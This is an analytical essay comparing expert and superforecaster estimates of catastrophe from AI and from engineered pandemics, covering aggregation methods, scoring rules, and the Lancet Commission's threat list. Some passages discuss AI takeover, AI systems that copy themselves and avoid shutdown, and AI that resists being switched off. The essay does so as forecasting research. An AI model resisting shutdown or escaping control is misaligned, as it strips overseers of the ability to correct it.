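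#### What the reviewers questioned

The Unjournal published two expert reviews of the XPT's report in the summer of 2024, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the report with the 2025 journal article, lists the evaluators' main concerns. They questioned the choice of experts, criticized the methods of averaging, and asked whether showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored them and whether the researchers had done enough about dropouts.

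The anchoring concern applies to both AI and disease, since there were published estimates of both. A related problem is that, after the first stage, participants could see who had made each forecast. The article concedes that allowing this "may have been a mistake", because people find it harder to abandon a position they have taken in public.

Dropouts could affect the disease estimates more, because half of an already small group left before the final survey. Karger considers attrition a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds but a small one for the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. That argument holds for the questions participants debated but is weaker for extinction from pathogens, where the superforecasters' medians fell about tenfold between the first survey and the last.

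The evaluators also said that the confidence intervals didn't properly capture the uncertainty. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the participants' answers. This method shows how much a median might change with a different sample of similar people, but not with a different kind of expert or another way of asking the questions.

### Three ways to average

If five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 5.2%.

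A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. *Mathematically Aggregating Expert Judgments*, the manual for a software package, describes taking the logarithm of each person's odds, averaging the logarithms, and converting the result back into a probability.

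L = (1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

P = e^L / (1 + e^L)

For these five people, L is −5.01 and P is about 0.66%.

Each method suits a different view of why the panel disagrees. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the five is right and nobody knows which. The 20% estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, which a government deciding how much to spend on prevention shouldn't ignore. But if the panelist who said 20% had said 60%, the mean would rise to 13.2%.

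The geometric mean of odds treats a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% as about as important as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. That seems right if people's errors tend to multiply, for example because each person estimates a chain of steps and misjudges several. But very low answers can greatly affect the result. If the most optimistic person said one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the result would fall tenfold, to 0.07%, although few people can tell those two probabilities apart. A single answer of zero would make the average zero, so researchers have to drop zeros or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

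None of these changes would affect the median, which also did well on the XPT's short-run questions. But the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. It would still be 1% if the two highest answers were 90% and 99%.

More elaborate ways of combining forecasts might be more accurate than a simple average or median. The Unjournal's *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)* quotes a 2021 study by Hanea and colleagues in which most of the methods tested beat both, though most were about equally accurate. Many such methods give more weight to people who were accurate on earlier questions, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

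#### Why the spread matters

The choice of average hardly matters when people roughly agree. The table compares the first panel with an invented second panel whose members answered 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.3% and 2%.

| | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that disagrees widely | 1% | 5.2% | 0.66% |
| Panel that roughly agrees | 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| First divided by second | 1 | 4.7 | 0.7 |

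If the first panel were judging AI and the second disease, the same ten answers would show equal risks when compared by median. AI would appear almost five times as dangerous as disease by arithmetic mean, and about a third less dangerous by geometric mean.

Real forecasts of AI risk look much more like the first panel. Among the XPT's superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Their answers were more spread out for AI than for nuclear war or natural causes of extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean for AI was more than three times the median. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the median with three kinds of mean for the XPT's extinction forecasts and finds that the highest of the four is 12 to 179 times the lowest, depending on the risk.

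Even the ranking of two risks can depend on which percentile of the forecasts is used. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was about five times their median for nuclear war. But at the 5th percentile of the XPT's nonzero answers, among the most optimistic forecasters, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* puts the yearly risk from nuclear war at about seven times the risk from AI.

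Opinion may be more divided on AI than on pandemics, but this is less certain, because biosecurity forecasters also disagree widely. In one survey on human-caused epidemics, estimates in the top quarter were at least 200 times those in the bottom quarter. If opinion on AI is more divided, publishing arithmetic means instead of medians would probably widen the gap between the AI and disease estimates, and publishing geometric means of odds would probably narrow it.

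## Tests of which forecasters to believe

When two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 100, which group to believe matters more than which average to use. On questions that have resolved, superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate overall, though the experts were less wrong about AI. Two months of structured debate did not change either group's estimates much. In forecasts that ran for up to 25 years, specialists were more accurate than generalists on one subject but not on another. None of these tests involved an event comparable to the death of a tenth of humanity, so they give only weak reasons to prefer one group's estimate for 2100.

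### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known answers. They concerned biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in standard deviations from the median participant. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

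Individual participants didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change gives every catastrophe a probability of zero, and will have an excellent record until one occurs. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

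The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results of three language model tests and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
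| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the surprisingly fast improvement of language models could explain all four results. Counted as one surprise, the results favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

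The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps people tend to expect fast progress in their own field and the AI experts were right because AI did progress quickly.

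The institute's summary has no separate score for biology, so these results don't show who judges disease better. Superforecasters came closer than virologists to the result of the later laboratory trial with novices, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. The one on international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths is unlikely to show which group is more accurate, because both expected about two by then. AI offers a better test, since superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

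Another approach is to trust the most accurate forecasters, whether they are experts or superforecasters. The institute divided XPT participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so trusting the most accurate forecasters doesn't favor a higher or lower estimate. However, this comparison used accuracy across all subjects, and people who were right about AI might differ from the rest.

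### AI progress and AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a member of LEAP's panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

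AI researchers also overestimated by decades how long AI would take to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Errors like these affect estimates of catastrophic risk because most forecasters think faster progress is more dangerous. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the XPT's superforecasters had assumed slow progress and accepted the same fivefold ratio, learning that progress was rapid would raise their estimate from 2.13% to about 11%, close to the AI experts' 12%. The real adjustment should be smaller, since they must already have assigned some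 probability to rapid progress.

Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They have been wrong about what AI can do but mostly right about how slowly it changes the economy. The risk of catastrophe depends on more than the abilities they misjudged, since a system that can prove famous theorems can't necessarily defeat the people who run it.

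*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. General-purpose models, the kind that make AIRO's catastrophe forecasts, are about six months behind. But AI forecasters have underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If AI and human forecasters both tend to underestimate AI, their agreement is weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

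When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?"). The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. As in the 2025 biosecurity survey, a conditional forecast can reflect not only what X causes but also what X implies about the rest of the world.

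The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which they can't do in the real world. They could eventually use such experiments to judge how much to trust forecasts like the fivefold rise in epidemic risk expected from more capable AI, although a game is much simpler than a laboratory or a government.

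### Two months of debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) looked for causes of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts other than their views on the speed of progress. A disagreement about speed alone would end once people saw how fast AI advanced. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

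The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected them to give estimates above 10%. The organizers chose the two groups for their disagreement, so the relevant result is whether the gap between them closed. The size of the gap is not evidence of how divided experts are in general.

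The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's views and suggest questions they might disagree on. Most skeptics also attended sessions with AI risk specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

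The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. This is narrower than Ord's definition, because an AI takeover that left billions of people alive wouldn't count. The table gives each group's median answer to this and several other questions.

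| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

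Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so even the small fall from 25% to 20% was partly a response to the news.

Both groups could summarize their opponents' main arguments, so the stalemate doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list of their opponents' arguments left out the concerned participants' claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This omission is rather important, because the skeptics' own leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

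This outcome is fairly common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

#### How much the near-term questions explained

The organizers and participants thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", which were mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's views about 2100. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to come true, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux, consistent beliefs must satisfy

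P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

The researchers calculated what probability each person would give the outcome being forecast (U) if the crux (C) did not come true. In one of their examples, a skeptic gives U a 1% chance and C a 20% chance. She would raise her estimate for U to 3.37% if C happened, so it would fall to 0.41% if C didn't.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if several more years passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink their gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

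The arithmetic makes a much larger effect unlikely. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect a more than 10% chance of moving up to 1%, because that alone would put her present estimate above 0.1%. And if two people agree on how likely a crux is, neither can expect the answer to bring their estimates closer on average, because each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. A good crux therefore has to be one whose likelihood they already disagree about.

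The XPT had already provided some similar evidence. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. That gap seems small compared with their disagreement about extinction.

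#### Deeper disagreements

As the table shows, both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics thought AI would remain unable to do some tasks, physical abilities would matter, and society would adapt. They expected humans to remain the main force in the world for another four centuries. Their 30% estimate for severe harm within 1,000 years includes extinction, certain large falls in population, and a steep drop in human well-being.

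Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that less intelligent species, such as large mammals, have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as humans did on most continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

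Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that it may come from the positions people were defending, since predicting a break with history requires a theory to explain it, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable. That reader thought an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records was strong evidence that it isn't good enough, especially when its supporters would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

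This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the skeptics earned their records mostly on questions where slow change was a good assumption. Many of the same habits led superforecasters to underestimate AI progress. Their skepticism of a complicated argument is therefore better evidence against it when the argument is about, say, a war or an election than when it is about AI.

#### Why the gap is different for pathogens

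In the XPT, experts and superforecasters differed on the risk of catastrophe by a factor of almost six for AI and about four for engineered pathogens. On the risk of extinction, they differed by a factor of eight for AI and 100 for engineered pathogens. In percentage points, the gap was larger for AI on both catastrophe and extinction.

The adversarial collaboration suggests an explanation. Its participants disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The first two questions don't apply to an engineered pandemic, because dangerous viruses already exist and have no goals. The main remaining questions are how people would make and release the pathogen, how society would respond, and whether anyone would survive.

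The chance that a pandemic causes extinction depends heavily on whether the last survivors would escape, but the chance that it kills a tenth of humanity hardly does. With AI, people disagree about an earlier step, whether a hostile system would exist at all, so their estimates differ widely even for events that would leave many survivors. In the collaboration, the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity differed by a factor of 32. This explanation is only an inference for disease, because the XPT's organizers kept the most severe pathogen questions out of the debate.

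### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

For questions about 2100, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other groups' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might encourage honest work. In its example, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, answer 100 million after a quick search, or build a serious model and answer 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match.

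All three could win by answering zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and believe that careful research would lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too. In practice, the method divides forecasters into teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

The paper's more general model lets a forecaster care about the truth as well as the prize. If θ is the true value and f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, her best answer is

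f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[f̄]) / (α + π)

where E means what she expects given her own research, α is how much she values being right, and π is the size of the prize. If everyone's research is unbiased, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about the others, so the two parts of the formula agree and she reports what she believes.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both groups share, because it never compares a forecast with the outcome. If everyone's research leads them to estimate the risk at three times its true value, they will still predict one another well and collect the prize. The method measures agreement, which is evidence of accuracy only if there is some other reason to think the target group is accurate.

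The method can also penalize forecasters for using private knowledge. An AI researcher who knew of an alarming unpublished result would score better by ignoring it when predicting the superforecasters' median, unless she thought they knew it too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. Large teams can therefore help find public but obscure facts, such as those in a little-known newspaper article, but they don't solve the problem for information a company keeps secret.

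Reciprocal scoring performed encouragingly on questions that resolved within a month, though slightly less so than its headline result suggests. When the researchers scored people's whole range of forecasts instead of only their middle estimate, participants who expected to be scored against actual outcomes were somewhat more accurate than those who expected to be scored against superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters also beat the reciprocal-scoring group on both measures. These results don't show that superforecasters are a good scoring target for questions about human extinction.

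### From months to decades

The average question in the tournaments where superforecasters earned their reputation stayed open for 214 days. The XPT's questions about 2100 covered 78 years, about 130 times as long. Old forecasts could show how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead, but Open Philanthropy notes in its review that they are often too vague to score, or that nobody can find the data to check them.

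The best evidence comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could not score in full until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how well people predicted the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, countries on their list declared themselves nuclear powers in 12% of cases, and borders changed in 23%.

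Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage didn't come just from predicting proliferation more often. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against the others' 0.092. Errors also grew over time about 2.5 times as fast in border forecasts as in nuclear forecasts.

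Long-range forecasting skill therefore exists, at least on some subjects, but the study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with no values between 0% and 10%. The study also compared specialists with well-educated generalists rather than superforecasters, so it doesn't show which of the XPT's groups to prefer.

In 1997 the participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the question closest to a catastrophe, because that had not happened since 1945.

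| Within | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the experts scored better. But this is only weak evidence for their lower estimate, because the experts' average forecast implied an 89% chance of that outcome and the others' implied 82%, a ratio of 1.09 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues can't score the 100-year forecasts until 2097. On those, the better forecasters barely differed from the rest, so their greater skill doesn't help in choosing between a high and a low estimate.

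The same calculation for AI is even less informative. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. If no catastrophe occurs by then, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1, whereas a catastrophe would favor the experts by 35 to 1.

Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking and given the experts the worst scores. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such risks because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Under that rule, if an event occurs, a forecast of 0.01% receives a penalty of 9.2 points and a forecast of 1% receives 4.6, while their Brier scores are almost equal at 0.9998 and 0.98. Logarithmic scoring might discourage complacency, but it still can't distinguish between the two forecasters until the event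 occurs.

These results give somewhat more support to long-range forecasts of natural pandemics than to those of AI catastrophe. Epidemics, like nuclear proliferation, have known causes and earlier cases, although the worst epidemics are much rarer than anything in Tetlock's study. AI has not been a slow-moving subject.

### The reference-class objection

A reference class is a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class and no tested theory from which to calculate its probability. They said forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which nobody can show to be accurate for such an event. They concluded that the resulting estimates are too unreliable to guide government policy.

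The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes a related complaint about people quoting a personal probability that AI will kill everyone. Tetlock improved forecasting by making people define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, but waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of everyone's death. Harford also thinks an accurate number may be of little use. Planners at a computer company once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether the power would come from the large mainframes they sold or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, people could know that the probability of AI catastrophe was 5% and still not know which disaster to prevent.

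Defenders of the estimates can answer that governments have to decide how much to spend on each danger anyway, and that a decision made without numbers still depends on somebody's rough idea of the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against its dangers, treats the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe but warns that they may be wrong. An analyst can run such a calculation with each group's figures. If the conclusion changes, a government at least knows that its policy depends on a disputed guess.

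One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought policy should be the same whether the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. This view is a good reason to act without waiting for forecasters to agree, but it also supports Harford's doubt that exchanging exact numbers helps much.

There is arguably more than one reference class for AI, too. The skeptics compared it with earlier technologies that changed the world gradually, and the concerned participants compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. These comparisons give very different starting points, and there is no agreement on which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a good reason to reject comparisons between close estimates, such as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for pathogens. It doesn't show that the AI risk is negligible, because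 someone who puts it at 0.0005% has no better reference class than someone who puts it at 10%.

Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as AIRO's, because people can check them and they may reveal something about larger risks. Researchers have hardly begun to collect a record of such events for AI. They have a long record of smaller epidemics, but the estimated chance of a catastrophe can still vary by a factor of almost 100 depending on which curve they fit to it.

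#### How far it applies to engineered pandemics

Engineered pathogens fall between natural epidemics and AI in how much evidence forecasters have. Forecasters can start from laboratory accident rates, past weapons programs and a few small biological attacks, so they can break the risk into parts, as Righetti did for lone attackers, and look for evidence on each one. For example, a laboratory trial can measure whether AI helps novices grow a virus, but there is no equally direct experiment on whether a future AI system would try to take over the world.

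But the evidence covers only events far smaller than a catastrophe. No engineered pathogen has caused a large epidemic, and the XPT's participants disagreed about which past attacks and accidents should count as precedents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie could estimate the risk of extinction from a laboratory accident only by assuming that one pandemic in 10,000 would end civilization, a number not based on any reference class. The objection therefore applies almost as strongly to extinction from an engineered pathogen as to extinction from AI. It is much weaker for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and weaker still for another natural pandemic like COVID-19.

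## Putting the two risks on one scale

An epidemic that someone designs with an AI system's help could count as an AI disaster, a pandemic or both. Depending on how we classify such epidemics, the XPT superforecasters' medians imply that an AI catastrophe is between three-quarters as likely and about twice as likely as a pandemic catastrophe. For extinction, the estimated risk from AI is much larger than the risk from pandemics under any of these classifications.

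### Outcome, period and respondents

A fair comparison uses the same outcome, period and respondents for both risks, and has a rule for handling causes that the two risks share. The XPT superforecasters' estimates come closest to meeting the first three conditions, since mostly the same people judged both risks up to 2100 with the same thresholds. LEAP and AIRO don't separate pandemics from other catastrophes, so they can't provide a ratio of the two risks.

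How the two risks compare depends on which outcome is used for both. The superforecasters' ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk is 1.2 for catastrophe and 32 for extinction, and neither ratio is more correct. One way to combine them is to estimate the share of humanity that each risk is expected to kill. Clancy (2024), a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, did this for engineered pathogens in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. To convert the XPT's probabilities into deaths, Clancy assumed that a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, but not everyone, kills 20% on average.

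The table applies the same assumption to both risks. For AI, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.38% chance that everyone dies and a 1.75% chance that a fifth of humanity dies. The expected loss is 0.38% + 0.2 × 1.75%, or 0.73% of humanity.

| | Pathogens | AI | Ratio of AI to pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.37% | 0.73% | 2.0 |
| Domain experts | 1.6% | 4.8% | 3.0 |

The superforecasters' ratio depends heavily on the 20%, which Clancy chose for disease. If AI catastrophes that stop short of extinction kill half of humanity on average, the ratio rises to 3.4. Counting deaths also ignores everyone who would have been born later. Valuing those lives highly gives extinction more weight, which moves the ratio toward 32.

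### Epidemics that fall under both risks

XPT participants forecast whether AI would "cause" human extinction and whether a pathogen would be "the cause of death" for more than 1% of humanity. The AI question is about what is responsible for the deaths, and the pathogen question is about how people die, so one event can satisfy both. For example, if an AI caused human extinction by releasing a lethal pathogen, that event would count under both questions.

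Hadshar lists biological weapons among the ways XPT participants thought AI could kill people, along with nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. The XPT's figure for AI therefore probably includes some pandemics, and its figures for pathogens may include the same ones.

LEAP's wording is more ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute says the panel's question is about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", but elsewhere in the same post calls the catastrophe "AI-related". If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a virus, the result would be AI-related but arguably not directly caused by AI. The panelists' disagreement about AI's share of the total risk may therefore partly reflect how they classify such cases rather than how dangerous they think AI is.

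AIRO's models forecast catastrophes in which AI is "the proximate cause", as the Forecasting Research Institute puts it. Lawyers use this term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. Another person's deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, so if a terrorist used an AI system's advice, the proximate cause might be the terrorist rather than the AI. But AIRO also lists human-caused epidemics, which people can cause without using AI, among its "AI-related incidents".

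The table gives the most natural reading of each study's wording.

| Study | AI releases a pathogen by itself | A person makes a pathogen with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| XPT | AI and pathogens | Pathogens, and perhaps AI |
| LEAP | AI | AI if "AI-related" is enough, otherwise unclear |
| AIRO | AI | Probably not an AI catastrophe, but counts as a human-caused epidemic |

#### How much the rule matters

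Suppose a forecaster sees three mutually exclusive ways a catastrophe could happen. The forecaster estimates a 2% chance that AI causes one without pathogens, a 1% chance that a pathogen made with AI's help does, and a 1% chance that a pathogen unrelated to AI does.

| Rule for AI-assisted pathogens | AI | Pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as AI | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Count them as pandemics | 2% | 2% | 1 |
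| Count them as both | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, but AI comes out either three times as dangerous as pandemics or equally dangerous, depending on which risk the shared epidemics are counted under. Counting them under both makes the two risks add up to 5%, although the chance of a catastrophe is 4%.

Nobody asked the XPT's participants how much their answers overlapped, but their medians put a rough limit on it. The overlap would be largest if every catastrophe from an engineered pathogen involved AI and every participant counted it under both risks. The next table shows the ratios of AI risk to pathogen risk in that case, under each rule.

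| | Count shared epidemics as AI | Count them as pandemics | Count them as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 211 | 31 | 32 |
| Domain experts, catastrophe | 14 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Domain experts, extinction | 300 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The real overlap is presumably smaller, which would bring the ratios in each row closer together. AI could also help someone release an unmodified virus, so the limit isn't exact. Only the superforecasters' ranking for catastrophe depends on the rule. In the other three rows, the estimate for AI is still higher even if every shared epidemic counts toward pandemics, although AI's lead in the experts' estimates shrinks to a factor of about two.

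#### Degrees of help

"AI's help" covers very different cases. An AI system might design and release a virus without human involvement, or a skilled terrorist might ask a chatbot why an experiment failed. By 2050, AI may be as ordinary in laboratories as computers are now. Attributing to AI every epidemic in which it played some part would then leave little besides natural outbreaks in the pandemic category.

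Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate what share of lung cancers would not have happened without smoking. Their method could also divide epidemics between AI and other causes. The experts in the July 2025 biosecurity survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. Taken at face value, these figures mean that four-fifths of the human-caused epidemics after such an advance in AI would not have happened without it. Each epidemic would count as 0.8 of an event for AI and 0.2 for other causes, much as the XPT counts a suspected laboratory escape as a fraction of an event.

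In the invented case, AI would then have 2.8% and pandemics 1.2%, a ratio of 2.3, which add up to the correct 4%. This seems the fairest rule, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can observe how many epidemics there would have been without AI, and part of the experts' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect what they inferred about the rest of the world.

### The Lancet Commission's list of threats

These choices affect published rankings, including one from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an expert group that the medical journal announced in 2022. The Commission presented its findings on 17 threats at a conference in Berlin on October 11, 2026. According to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), it judged that two had "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, "including using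 AI to create new bioweapons". It listed "naturally occurring pandemics" among the other 15, with obesity, smoking and air pollution.

The Commission therefore counts biological weapons made with AI's help under AI, not pandemics. That avoids double counting, but none of the 17 headings clearly covers a pathogen engineered without AI or one that escapes from a laboratory. If half of the 1% for pathogens unaided by AI in the invented case came from such events, the Commission's headings would give AI 3% and pandemics 0.5%. AI would look six times as dangerous as pandemics, and the other 0.5% would not appear under any heading.

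According to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026), the Commission had no historical record to model, so it used the XPT's medians for extinction from AI, about 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the threat as the "malicious use" of AI, which suggests people using AI to do harm, but the XPT's question covered extinction from AI by any route. Hadshar's summary shows that participants also discussed AI systems that, without anybody intending harm, resist being shut down or use up resources people need. If the Commission means only misuse by people, 0.4% and 3% are upper limits for that risk.

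The XPT's estimates for engineered pathogens could also have led to a different list. The tournament's biorisk experts gave them a 1% chance of causing extinction, about twice what the nuclear experts gave nuclear war. By that standard, engineered pathogens belong in the top group in their own right, not only as something AI might help people make. The superforecasters' median estimates, however, made nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

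The Commission also considered mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Dockrill reports that the Commission left it out because nobody has made such an organism yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. Both reasons also apply to an AI system that could kill everyone, but forecasters had already estimated that risk. Whether such a list includes a threat may therefore depend partly on whether a forecasting tournament has covered it.

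#### Probabilities and years of healthy life

The Commission measures most threats in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which count years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. For each threat it compares a plausible best case with a plausible worst case from 2025 to 2100, and the difference is the loss that policy could prevent. Each of the 15 lower threats exceeds a billion DALYs, compared with about 500 million lost to COVID-19.

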